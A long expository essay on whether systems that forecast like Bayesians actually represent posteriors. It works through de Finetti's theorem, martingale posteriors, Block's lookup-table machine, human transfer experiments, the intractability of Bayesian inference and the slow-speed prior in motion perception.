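The machines also give a probability of 0.105 to heads, tails, heads and to tails, heads, heads. A sequence is *exchangeable* if its probability does not depend on the order of its observations, as is the case here. In 1937 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone with exchangeable forecasts for an endless series of tosses is forecasting as if a coin had a fixed but unknown bias. For any particular sequence of n tosses with s heads,

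P(sequence) = ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) dΠ(θ)

Here θ is a possible bias, Π is a prior over biases, and the integral is an average over biases weighted by Π. Only one Π makes the equation true for all sequences. For the posterior machine and the counting machine, that prior puts probability 1/2 on 0.7 and 1/2 on 0.3, so someone who had only the forecasting rule could work out what is in the bag. The prior determines the posterior after every history through Bayes' theorem.

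Laplace's *rule of succession* shows how to recover a prior. After S heads in n tosses, it forecasts heads with probability (S + 1)/(n + 2). This is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two. The probability of k heads in a row is therefore

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × k/(k + 1) = 1/(k + 1)

A coin with bias θ lands heads k times in a row with probability θ^k. Laplace's rule gives this run a probability of 1/(k + 1), so the prior behind the rule must give θ^k an average of 1/(k + 1) for every k. This average is the prior's *k-th moment*. Only the uniform prior, which treats all biases from 0 to 1 alike, has these moments, because the moments of a distribution on a bounded interval determine the distribution. A forecaster could still use Laplace's rule without ever thinking about a uniform prior.

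*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) gives two conditions that together make a forecasting rule exchangeable. Its forecasts must not depend on the order of past observations, and after every history it must give "heads, then tails" the same probability as "tails, then heads". A rule that gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss and 0.9 on every later one meets the first condition, since it ignores past outcomes. But it fails the second, because it gives heads-tails a probability of 0.05 and tails-heads a probability of 0.45.

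De Finetti's theorem also requires the sequence to be infinite. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and someone draws both, one at a time. Red-blue and blue-red are equally probable, so the two draws are exchangeable. But red-red is impossible, and no prior over biases can rule it out while giving red a probability of 1/2 on each draw.

Under an exchangeable rule, the share of heads will converge to a limit with probability 1, and Π is the rule's probability distribution for that limit. The hypothesis that the coin has a bias of 0.7 thus amounts to a prediction that the share of heads will approach 0.7, and the theorem does not require the bias to be a physical property of anything. Fortini and Petrone explain that de Finetti regarded parameters such as θ only as tools for forecasting future observations from past ones.

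### One forecast determines only a mean

For exchangeable coin tosses, the forecast for the next toss is the *posterior mean* of the coin's bias. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, show how much of the posterior this forecast leaves undetermined. Suppose an engineer gives a component a 0.1 probability of failing, averaged over the failure rates the engineer considers possible. If the engineer is certain that the rate is 0.1, the probability that four components all fail is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. If the engineer thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the probability is the average of 0.01⁴ and 0.19⁴, or about 0.00065. The forecast for a single component is 0.1 in both cases, but four failures are more than six times as likely in the second, because each failure makes the higher rate more probable.

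Other posteriors with the same mean are even more extreme. If there is a 10% chance that every component fails and a 90% chance that none does, all four fail with probability 0.1. So a forecast of 0.1 that one component fails is compatible with any probability from 0.0001 to 0.1 that all four fail.

The probability of k heads in a row is the k-th moment of the posterior. For k = 2, it equals the square of the mean plus the variance. After two heads, the counting machine forecasts another with probability 0.638. The square of that is about 0.407 and the variance of the corresponding posterior is about 0.021, so the probability of two more heads is 0.428. An observer can get the same number from two one-step forecasts, by multiplying 0.638 by 0.671, the machine's forecast after a third head.

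Polson and Zantedeschi prove that predicting each further step requires one more moment of the posterior, which the lower moments generally do not determine, and that the probabilities of runs of every length together determine the posterior. Their proof depends on θ lying between 0 and 1. Some distributions over an unbounded range, such as the log-normal, share all their moments with other distributions.

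Real systems produce only finitely many forecasts. The seven-row table in the first section covers histories of up to two tosses. Its forecasts fix the probabilities of all sequences of three tosses, and so the first three moments of the prior. A second bag, in which three quarters of the coins are fair, one eighth have a bias of 0.9 and one eighth have a bias of 0.1, has the same first three moments as the original (0.5, 0.29 and 0.185). A Bayesian who believes in this bag therefore makes the same forecast in all seven rows. After two heads, that Bayesian gives the fair coin a posterior of about 0.65 and the 0.9 coin about 0.35, and thinks there are no 0.7 coins. The forecasts differ after three heads, at 0.671 for the original bag and 0.697 for the new one.

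Adding the eight histories of three tosses to the table is enough to identify the original bag. The expression (θ − 0.3)²(θ − 0.7)² is zero for the two biases in the bag and positive for all others, and its average depends only on a prior's first four moments, which the longer table fixes. The average must therefore be zero under any prior that fits the table, so all of that prior's probability must be on 0.3 and 0.7. In contrast, no finite table of forecasts from Laplace's rule excludes every prior except the uniform one, because slight ripples in the uniform prior can leave any finite number of moments unchanged.

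### Martingale posteriors

Statisticians usually start with a prior and a likelihood and derive forecasts from them. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, start with the forecasts and describe priors and likelihoods as "merely intermediate tools". In their view, we are uncertain about a parameter because we are missing data, and if we had all the data, we could calculate the parameter.

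Their method fills in the missing data by simulation. It draws the next observation at random from the current forecast, adds it to the data, updates the forecast, and repeats these steps a very large number of times. It then calculates the parameter from the completed data. Running the whole procedure many times gives many values of the parameter, and the distribution of these values is the *martingale posterior*.

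Suppose we do this with the counting machine after two heads. The first simulated toss lands heads with probability 0.638, the machine adjusts d, and we use its new forecast to simulate the next toss. In each long simulation, the share of heads approaches either 0.7 or 0.3, and it approaches 0.7 in about 84.5% of them. This recovers the posterior machine's weight from the counting machine's forecasts alone. A 1949 theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob guarantees that if the forecasts come from a Bayesian model of this kind, the simulation returns the model's usual posterior.

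The method works only if the simulated forecasts converge. Fong and colleagues ensure this by requiring them to form a *martingale*, which means that the next forecast equals the current one on average, by the forecaster's own probabilities. S/n had the same property. After one head, for example, the counting machine's next forecast will be 0.638 with probability 0.58 and 0.5 with probability 0.42, which averages to its current 0.58.

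A Bayesian model of exchangeable data always has the martingale property. The average of its possible next forecasts is its current probability of heads on the toss after next, and because order makes no difference, that equals its current probability of heads on the next toss. A forecaster who violates the property therefore can't have such a model, so researchers have used the property to test language models. But a forecaster can satisfy it without having such a model.

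For example, one form of *exponential smoothing* starts with a forecast of 0.5 for heads and, after each toss, moves the forecast a fifth of the way towards 1 if the coin landed heads or towards 0 if it landed tails. If the current forecast p is the probability of heads, the forecast rises by 0.2(1 − p) with probability p and falls by 0.2p with probability 1 − p, so its expected change is zero. But the forecast is 0.48 after heads and then tails, and 0.52 after tails and then heads. No prior over the coin's bias could produce these forecasts, because forecasts from such a prior don't depend on the order of the tosses.

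Simulating future tosses from this rule still gives a martingale posterior. Every simulated forecast approaches 0 or 1, because each toss moves it a fifth of the way towards one or the other. After one head, it approaches 1 in 60% of simulations and 0 in the other 40%. This looks like a posterior of 0.6 for a two-headed coin and 0.4 for a two-tailed one, but a Bayesian considering only those two coins would have been certain after the first toss. Each of the rule's martingale posteriors is a valid probability distribution, but updating one by Bayes' rule does not produce the next.

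If the rule moved a third of the distance after the first toss, a quarter after the second, a fifth after the third and so on, it would be Laplace's rule, which has a uniform prior. With fixed steps, the rule is not *stationary*, meaning that the probability it gives a pattern depends on when the pattern begins. For example, it gives heads-tails a probability of 0.2 on the first two tosses but 0.192 on the second and third. Berti and colleagues state the general result that a sequence is exchangeable exactly when it is stationary and its forecasts form a martingale.

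Forecasts that form a martingale become approximately exchangeable in the long run, so in that sense a prior eventually appears. Battiston and Cappello (2026), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, show that a weaker condition is enough. The probabilities for the next observation and for the one after it may differ, as long as the largest possible differences at each step have a finite sum. Their result covers kernel estimators, which forecast by smoothing over past observations and were not designed with a prior in mind. However, these priors describe only the limit. Without exchangeability, a martingale posterior based on finite data may not match any posterior that comes from a likelihood and a prior.

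### The same forecasts from different hypotheses

De Finetti's prior is unique only if we assume that each hypothesis is a possible bias of the coin and that the tosses are independent given the bias. Without these assumptions, even the simplest forecasting rule is consistent with very different priors.

Two Bayesians with different hypotheses would always make the same forecasts as a system that gives every coin toss a 0.5 probability of heads. The first has a single hypothesis, that the coin is fair, and always gives it a probability of 1. The second believes that the whole series of tosses was settled in advance. The second's hypotheses are all the infinite sequences of heads and tails, with a uniform prior over them. Each toss eliminates half of the remaining probability, and the rest is split evenly between sequences that continue with heads and those that continue with tails, so the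 forecast is still 0.5. After ten tosses, the second Bayesian has ruled out sequences that held all but 1/1024 of the prior probability, while the first has learned nothing.

We can describe any forecasting rule in both of these ways. By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, the rule determines a distribution over infinite sequences. We can treat that distribution as a prior and each sequence as a hypothesis, or treat the entire distribution as one hypothesis. For example, "Someone has drawn a coin from this bag and keeps tossing it" is a valid hypothesis, and it implies a forecast of 0.5 at first and 0.58 after a head. A Bayesian who is certain of this hypothesis makes the same forecasts as the posterior machine without ever changing the hypothesis's probability.

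If any hypotheses are allowed, every system that outputs a probability after each history is as-if Bayesian, including the exponential smoother. Berti and colleagues count any forecaster who directly chooses a rule as Bayesian, whatever distribution the rule implies. That is a reasonable way to classify statistical methods, but it doesn't help us find out which systems have credal states.

Sometimes the problem narrows the hypotheses to one kind of model, such as a *hidden Markov model*, which describes a process with a hidden state that produces an observation and then changes at random. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (2026) defines two such models as *output equivalent* if they give every finite sequence of observations the same probability. For example, a fair coin can be modeled with a single state that produces heads half the time. An equivalent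 model has one state that always produces heads and another that always produces tails, with an equal chance of starting in either and of moving to either after each toss. Only someone who uses the two-state model can learn from a toss which state the process was in.

We can always add states to a hidden Markov model without changing its outputs, as *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) points out. If we allow only the smallest model that produces the same outputs, then under mild conditions we can identify almost every hidden Markov model, apart from the names of its states. *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States* (2015) examines an exception, in which two states produce observations with the same probabilities. If every transition between states is also possible, infinitely many models of the same minimal size have identical outputs.

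The prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting any computable sequence also has two equivalent forms. In his version, a universal computer runs a program made of random coin flips, and the prior probability of a string is the probability that the output begins with it. Each program has one output, so the hypotheses are deterministic. Leonid Levin instead took a weighted average of all probabilistic processes whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter prove in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) that the two constructions produce the same set of priors over non-empty strings.

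We can get from programs to processes by splitting each program into a code that selects a machine and an input for that machine. Adding up all the programs that start with the same code gives a single probabilistic process, whose weight halves with each additional bit of code. If the selected machine copies its input, the process is a fair coin, and the separate programs are the predetermined sequences of heads and tails from the earlier example. The same forecast can therefore be an average over a vast number of deterministic programs or over a list of probabilistic processes, depending on whether we first combine the programs that share a code.

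The difference between two posteriors that give the same predictions is only notational if a system uses its posterior just to predict, or to choose actions whose rewards depend only on what it observes. The difference matters when the system's actions depend on the posterior itself, and not only on its predictions. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, places several agents in a grid next to a source of random noise. Two of them seek unpredictable observations and watch the noise forever. A third seeks changes in its own posterior. It ignores the noise and explores, because random observations do not affect the probabilities of its hypotheses.

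But suppose this third agent's hypotheses included every possible sequence of noise, instead of a single hypothesis that the source is random. Each observation would then eliminate most of them, so the agent would have reason to stay and watch. It would behave completely differently while making the same forecasts. So we can sometimes infer from a system's behaviour which hypotheses it uses, even if we can't tell from its forecasts.

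### Is a posterior that forecasts determine also represented?

The best case for the view that predicting well amounts to representing a posterior is a system with an exchangeable forecasting rule. At d = 2, the counting machine is disposed to make a particular forecast after every possible continuation, and together these forecasts determine a posterior of 0.845 for a bias of 0.7. If a bias is just a long-run share of heads, one could argue that having this posterior consists in being disposed to forecast this way. The argument somewhat resembles de Finetti's view of parameters, although he was writing about the meaning of probability, not the inner states of machines.

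However, one thing can determine another without representing it. A stone's position and velocity as it leaves someone's hand determine where it will land (ignoring wind), but the stone does not represent the landing place. The counting machine's dispositions also determine the probability of a hundred heads in a row, the square root of that probability, and infinitely many other quantities. If determining a number were enough to represent it, the machine would represent all of them.

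The same dispositions also determine a posterior over complete sequences, and a posterior of 1 for the single hypothesis that describes the whole bag. We need a reason to attribute the posterior over biases to the machine instead of one of these. Once we know the bias, past tosses don't help us predict future ones, so a posterior over biases keeps everything useful for prediction and leaves out the rest. That gives an observer a good reason to describe the machine in terms of biases, much like the standards of reasonableness that Lewis's interpreter applied to Karl. But it would support a claim about the machine only if the machine's own states or processes also divided the possibilities by bias.

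A system could also represent a posterior that its forecasts do not determine. Suppose the posterior machine shuts down permanently after its third forecast. It can then make only the seven forecasts in the short table, which fit the bag of mostly fair coins as well as they fit the original bag. Yet after two heads it still stores weights of 0.845 and 0.155, which it calculated using 0.7 and 0.3. If those weights represent a posterior for the two kinds of coin, they do so because of how the machine stores and uses them. The seven-row table machine makes the same forecasts but has no such weights, so nothing in it supports 0.845 for the 0.7 coin over 0.65 for a fair one.

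## Can a lookup table count as Bayesian?

After two heads, the table machine forecasts another head with probability 0.638 because someone wrote 0.638 next to "heads, heads". Few people would call that reasoning about coins. But the forecast is correct, so any objection has to be about how the machine works inside. Philosophers have argued about whether such objections are fair, mostly by imagining a much larger table that can carry on a conversation.

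### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block described this larger table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, a refinement of Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by typed conversation. Two parties could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour-long test, so a huge team could in principle list every conversation in which one party's lines make sense. The team might choose those lines by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

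The machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. After the interrogator's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. It replies sensibly to everything, yet according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls *psychologism*. He accepts that Martians with inner workings very different from ours could be intelligent, as long as they don't work like this machine.

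To answer the objection that he has simply given "intelligent" a new meaning, Block describes a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, taking White on one board and Black on the other. Jones seems brilliant until we find out that he is copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. We then stop crediting him with the moves, although they are as good as before. So in ordinary life, too, learning about someone's method can change our verdict on their performance.

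The table machine is a version of Block's example that is easy to build. If matching the posterior predictive were enough for inference, looking up a prediction in the machine's seven rows would count as inference, even though the machine never uses a prior or a likelihood.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the conversation machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it is unintelligent. The coin table's behaviour also eventually shows that it is a lookup table, because it has nothing to output after a third toss. But a test that stops after two tosses won't reveal this. Block thinks it is fair to fix the length of the test in advance, since people have limits too and couldn't keep up a conversation for five hundred years.

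### Who did the inference?

Suppose a programmer fills in the coin table by running a posterior machine on every history. Bayesian inference then takes place once for each row, before anyone tosses a coin. The table machine outputs the stored results, much as Jones passes on the grandmasters' moves. Block says the same of his conversation machine, whose programmers thought of the clever remarks it produces.

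However, copying can't be the reason the table is disqualified. Block says in a note that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort. An accident could also produce the coin table. If each of the seven forecasts were a random number with three decimal places, all seven would be right about once in 10²¹ attempts, so a correct table is excellent evidence that it wasn't filled in by chance.

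But that something need not have been Bayesian inference. A clerk could draw a coin from the bag, toss it three times, put it back, and repeat this 10,000 times. About 2,900 of the sequences would begin with two heads, and in about 1,850 of those the third toss would also be a head. The clerk could then divide 1,850 by 2,900 and write 0.638 in the row for "heads, heads" without considering any hypotheses about the coins.

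The computer scientist Drew McDermott disputes Block's verdict on the conversation machine in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He agrees that a table written by actors playing Aunt Bertha would only transmit the actors' thoughts after a delay, but a table could also come from a computer program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. Compilers often speed up programs by "unrolling" loops, which means writing out repeated steps one after another. McDermott proves that a series of such changes, none of which affects the program's replies, can turn an hour-long conversation program into the equivalent of Block's table. If the original program has mental states, he sees no plausible point in the series at which it would lose them.

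We can try the same thing with the posterior machine:

1. Replace its loop with a branching list of instructions, with one branch for each history. The machine still multiplies weights by likelihoods after each toss.
2. Have the compiler do those multiplications in advance, since all the numbers are fixed, and store the resulting weights on each branch. The machine now steps from one stored pair of weights to the next.
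3. Delete the weights, keeping only the forecasts. This leaves the table machine.

The machine plausibly stops being Bayesian at step 2, when it stops calculating posteriors from priors and likelihoods, or at step 3, when it stops storing weights. McDermott's question is harder to answer for intelligence because people disagree about what intelligence requires. Representing a posterior and calculating one are narrower notions, and a program can stop doing one and then the other without any change in its forecasts.

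### The size of the table

A table for histories of up to 100 tosses needs 2¹⁰¹ − 1 rows, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. At one carbon atom per row, it would weigh about 50 tonnes. The counting machine needs only 201 states, one for each value of d from −100 to 100. For histories of up to 200 tosses, the table would weigh about 32,000 times as much as the sun, while the counting machine would need 401 states.

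A lookup table for conversation would have to be far larger. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation, and McDermott estimates that a branching version of the table would have about 10¹⁷˒⁵⁰⁰ nodes. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) examines whether the laws of physics allow a memorising machine of this kind. According to the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), the paper concludes that such a machine could pass a conversation test of at most a few seconds.

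Block replies that his machine needs to be only logically possible, because his target is a claim about the concept of intelligence. That is a good reply to anyone who defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible conversation, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what a real system is doing when it converses well. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) focuses on how the table's resource needs grow. The table works in principle, but it needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. The interesting question is whether some other method could do the same with resources that grow only polynomially.

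One could therefore add to the definition of intelligence that a system must avoid this exponential growth as well as reply sensibly. Daniel Dennett pressed Block on this point. But as Block observes, the added condition concerns how the system works inside, so anyone who accepts it has accepted psychologism. The condition might also exclude us, because our brains may only postpone the exponential growth for long enough to get by.

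A coin machine's size is evidence about its mechanism. A pocket-sized device that forecasts correctly for every history of up to 100 tosses can't have a row for each history, so it must treat many histories alike. Several mechanisms can do this. The posterior machine needs exactly as many states as the counting machine, since its weights depend only on d. A device that counts the tosses and looks up the forecast in a 201-row table, with one row for each value of d, would be just as compact. Small size therefore doesn't rule out a lookup table or show that a device updates probabilities.

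Size also can't be the difference in kind between tables and reasoners. A table for ten tosses has 2,047 rows and would fit on a cheap chip, but it reasons no more than the 50-tonne table does. A better candidate is how each machine responds to added memory. If we give the counting machine a larger counter, its rule already settles what it will forecast after toss 101, whereas extra memory in the table machine stays blank until someone fills it in. This difference lies in the mechanism, and the full table's enormous size is a consequence of it. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) similarly describes how a lookup table with enough memory can reduce computing or inferring to a minimum.

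### Testing an untrained combination

Psychologists face this problem too, because people who practise a task with feedback often get close to the Bayesian answer but could have done so by memorising what to do in each situation. In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* (2009), Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian argue that near-optimal performance is necessary for a Bayesian account of the process but only weak evidence for it. They describe a process that combines perceptual cues almost optimally but hardly resembles a Bayesian calculation.

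One proposed test is *transfer*. The prior, the likelihood and the loss are separate parts of a Bayesian calculation, so someone who has learned them in some combinations should be able to handle a new combination immediately.

For example, suppose a second bag contains nine 0.7 coins for every 0.3 coin, and a careless assistant misreports one toss in five. A subject practises with the original bag and direct sight of the tosses, then with the original bag and the assistant, and then with the new bag and direct sight. The test pairs the new bag with the assistant. The assistant reports heads with probability 0.62 for a 0.7 coin and 0.38 for a 0.3 coin. After one reported head, the posterior for the 0.7 coin is therefore

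0.9 × 0.62 / (0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.38) ≈ 0.936

and the probability that the next toss really lands heads is about 0.67. A subject who has learned what is in each bag and how reliable the assistant is can work this out without more practice. A subject who has memorised a separate table for each training condition has no table for this one. (The counting machine would fail as well, because its formula has the original bag's prior built in.)

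Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, ran a test of this kind. Participants had to find a hidden octopus on a screen. Eight dots scattered around its true position served as the likelihood information, and feedback over many trials let participants learn a prior for where each of two octopuses tended to be. The best estimate is a weighted average of the centre of the dots and the mean of the prior, where the weight on the dots is

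w = (n/σ_L²) / (n/σ_L² + 1/σ_P²)

Here n is the number of dots, σ_L is their spread, and σ_P is the spread of the prior. For the wider prior, raising σ_L from 3% to 6% of the screen's width should lower the weight on the dots from about 0.85 to 0.58.

The participants practised with small and medium spreads for three blocks of 300 trials before the large spread appeared. In the first experiment, the 26 participants didn't give the widely scattered dots significantly less weight than the medium ones. Their weights also didn't improve with further practice, although one would expect improvement if they were gradually filling in a table. In a second experiment, 12 new participants were told that one octopus tended to stay in one area while the other moved around more. They gave the widely scattered dots less weight from the start, but still much more than a Bayesian would. In a third experiment,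 participants saw all three spreads from the beginning and still relied too much on the dots, so poor transfer can't fully explain the errors.

Kiryakova and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a clearer success. Participants learned one prior with two levels of uncertainty in the cue, then practised a second prior with only one of those levels. When the other level returned without feedback, they immediately weighted the cue differently from before.

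One difficulty with such tests is that people may misjudge how spread out the prior and the likelihood are but still combine them correctly. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, therefore devised a score that divides each person's change in weighting by the change a Bayesian with the same estimates would make. A score of 1 means Bayesian transfer, and 0 means no transfer. In their first experiment, participants practised two pairings of prior and dot spread and then faced a new one. They scored about 0.5 on average, and a second sample of 159 people gave a similar result.

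The second experiment varied the position of the new spread. The median score was 0.85 when the new spread lay between two practised ones, but 0.35 when it was larger than both. A replication found scores of 0.84 and 0.40. Someone who had learned how the dots are generated should do equally well in both cases. However, scores for the in-between spread varied widely from person to person, so this experiment is better evidence that people extrapolate badly than that they interpolate perfectly.

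Passing a transfer test doesn't rule out every table. A table that already has rows for the new bag with the assistant will give the right forecast, and experimenters can only test finitely many combinations. The test does rule out a table that the subject built solely from feedback in the training conditions. The test's strength therefore depends on knowing what the subject has experienced, which is easier for an invented game than for everyday sights and sounds. Lin and colleagues note that people transfer well with familiar cues, such as visual contrast. Evolution and a lifetime's experience may already have supplied the rows for those cases.

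Lin and colleagues also describe a reverse test, in which experimenters change the prior and the likelihood together so that the best response to each stimulus stays the same. In the octopus task, for example, doubling both σ_L and σ_P leaves w unchanged. Someone who has memorised responses should perform as before, while someone who represents the prior and the likelihood should do worse for a while as they relearn both. A temporary drop in performance would therefore be evidence of Bayesian calculation.

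### Learning to infer

Many systems fall between a lookup table and an explicit calculation. In *amortised inference*, a system learns a map from data to posteriors in advance, then reuses it for each new problem. Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman applied the idea to human reasoning in 2014. They found that people's answers to a simple question predicted their later answers to a complex question that contained it, which suggests that people store and reuse the results of past inferences.

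We could train a small neural network to do this for the coins. For each training example, we pick a prior at random, draw a coin from it and toss the coin several times. The network takes the prior and d as input and outputs a probability that the coin is a 0.7 coin, which we score with log loss. The posterior gets the lowest average loss, so training moves the network's outputs towards it, even though we score each output only against the coin we drew and never supply the posterior.

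Training doesn't settle how the network arrives at its answers. It might store something close to a list of examples and fill in the gaps between them, or it might learn an exact rule. In base-2 logarithms, the posterior log odds of the coins are the prior log odds plus 1.22d. A network that multiplies d by 1.22 and adds the prior log odds is applying Bayes' theorem, although nobody programmed it to. These two networks could agree throughout the training range and differ widely outside it.

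In 2020 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues proposed that people have a learned map with limited capacity, which is most accurate for the kinds of problem they meet often. They used this to explain why people give priors too little weight in some experiments and too much in others. Lin and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since transfer was worse outside the practised range. Participants may therefore have learned a map that approximates the posterior within that range. The evidence for this is indirect, because Lin and colleagues compared a Bayesian model with three simpler alternatives and found that the Bayesian model fitted best.

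A system can also learn to behave like a Bayesian without learning to output posteriors. In 2011 Thomas Weisswange and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it for successful responses. It learned to weight uncertain cues by their reliability, and kept doing so when the reliabilities changed. When two signals might have come from one object or from two, its behaviour came closest to that of a Bayesian who averages over both possibilities. The training rewarded only actions, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the model had learned anything that represents a probability.

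### When Bayesian inference takes too long

The coin problem is easy because it has only two hypotheses. A doctor considering 50 diseases, any combination of which a patient might have, faces 2⁵⁰ possibilities, or about 10¹⁵. Checking a million of them per second would take about 36 years, and each additional disease would double the time. Some problems of this kind have shortcuts, but exact Bayesian inference in general is *NP-hard*, so if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

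In 2011 Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued that approximation alone doesn't make Bayesian inference tractable for the brain, because most forms of approximate inference are just as intractable as exact inference when there are no restrictions on the inputs. *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* (Kwisthout and van Rooij, 2013) distinguishes three things that "approximate" could mean. Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in another. If we want the most probable explanation of a patient's symptoms, we might settle for an explanation that is almost as probable, for one that includes most of the same diseases, or for a method that usually finds the best explanation but sometimes fails.

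Restricting the inputs can make inference much faster. Kwisthout and van Rooij give an example where the time to find the best explanation, once the other variables are fixed, grows in proportion to cᵗ × n, where n is the number of variables, c is the largest number of values a variable can take, and t is the *treewidth*, which is low when connections between variables are mostly local. For 100 two-valued variables with a treewidth of 5, this is 3,200, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ combinations in a brute-force search. They conclude that anyone who explains fast human inference by approximation should say which kind of approximation they mean and which features of real situations make it feasible.

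### Five readings of "as if"

Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, who defend Bayesian models of cognition, thought that it stops being a problem that Bayesian calculations can be intractable once we take the models as descriptions of behaviour. On their view, people can behave optimally without calculating what is optimal, just as birds fly without calculating aerodynamics. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (2014), van Rooij, Wright and colleagues identify five possible meanings of "as if" and argue that none of them avoids the intractability.

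On one reading, people produce the Bayesian answers by some physical process that isn't computation. Researchers have claimed that soap bubbles quickly solve the NP-hard problem of finding the shortest network that connects a set of points, but such claims have not held up. Van Rooij and colleagues see no reason to think that any physical system, including a bird's wing, can solve such problems quickly.

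The computation would be just as hard if it were unconscious or took place in a neural network that doesn't manipulate symbols. NP-hardness is a property of the mapping from inputs to outputs, so it applies to every algorithm that computes that mapping, whether or not the algorithm looks like a probability calculation.

On a third reading, evolution or learning does the computation in advance. If this means only that evolution selected which mapping a brain should compute, the brain still has to compute it. But if evolution or learning has worked out every answer beforehand, the brain is a lookup table and only has to retrieve them. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that this could escape the problem, but they think it implausible for most human abilities, because people can understand endlessly many new sentences and sort endlessly many new collections of objects. Size is again a problem too,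 since a table covering every combination of 50 symptoms needs 2⁵⁰ rows. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) examines three related proposals in which evolution supplies an efficient mind. In all three, the intractability moves to the evolutionary process that has to find that mind.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if people use heuristics, fast rules of thumb that sometimes give a different answer from the Bayesian model, then the model doesn't describe what people compute. If the model is intractable and the heuristic is fast, the two must disagree on infinitely many inputs, and experimental results on those inputs can't support both.

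On the remaining reading, people's answers stay within some limit of the Bayesian ones. This is a more careful claim, but approximating within a limit is often intractable too. Van Rooij and colleagues say that tractable cases exist but are the exception, and that anyone who relies on one has to show that it is tractable.

A defender of Chater and Oaksford could reply that an intractable model is still useful until someone finds a better one. Van Rooij and colleagues agree, and say that such models have sometimes led to important results. They object only to treating intractability as permanently irrelevant, because a finished explanation would have to include the mapping people actually compute.

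A second reply is that intractability results cover all possible inputs, including many that nobody ever meets. Van Rooij and colleagues also accept this and base their own reading of "as if" on it. People might compute a restricted mapping that agrees with the Bayesian model on ordinary inputs and differs from it elsewhere. They would then behave as if they were computing the full model under normal conditions. Similarly, a bird can fly in ordinary winds but not in a violent enough storm.

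Any as-if claim depends on the range of inputs it covers. The intractability argument applies even to claims like Friedman and Savage's, which don't specify a process, because people can't match a mapping across all inputs if it is too hard for any process to compute. Over a narrower range, they might match it by updating probabilities, using a learned map, or, if the range is small enough, consulting a table.

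## Does the success of a Bayesian model show that the probabilities are real inner states?

Suppose people behave like Bayesians over some range of inputs. *Realists* think a successful Bayesian model describes, at least roughly, credal states and transitions that the system really has. *Instrumentalists* think the model only summarises the mapping from inputs to outputs. The two sides mostly accept the same experimental results but disagree about what those results are evidence for. A common example in this debate is a model of how people see motion.

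### The slow-speed prior

If you watch a long straight edge through a small hole, you can see only the part of its motion at right angles to the edge, because sliding along the edge makes no visible difference. The same problem arises in vision because each initial measurement covers only a small patch of the image. A single moving edge is compatible with many velocities, so the visual system has to combine measurements from several edges to determine the velocity.

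People sometimes misjudge how a shape is moving. A thin rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally when its contrast with the background is high, but diagonally when the contrast is low. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at both contrasts. One older theory was that the visual system finds the single velocity that fits every edge, which predicts horizontal motion. Another was that it averages the motions at right angles to the edges, which predicts diagonal motion. Each theory fits some of the displays, so explaining them all would require a further rule for switching between the two.

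Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, replaced these rules with one Bayesian estimator. It assumes that the measurements are noisy and that slow velocities are more probable than fast ones. Its prior is a bell curve centred on no motion at all, and its estimate is the mean of the posterior. For a pattern that can move only left or right, their equation reduces to

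estimated speed = true speed × C / (C + k)

Here C measures how sharply brightness varies across the image, and it is proportional to the square of the contrast. The constant k is (σ/σ_P)², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and σ_P is that of the prior. If C is nine times k, the estimate is 90% of the true speed. Halving the contrast divides C by four, so the estimate falls to 69%. Low contrast broadens the likelihood, so the prior has more influence.

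People typically see low-contrast patterns as moving more slowly, which Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014) call the "Thompson effect". This effect may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. The same trade-off explains the rhombuses. The edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so they carry little information about motion along their length. When the edges are also faint, the prior favours the slowest velocity that roughly fits them, which is diagonal. The edges of a fat rhombus point in very different directions, so they determine the velocity even at low contrast.

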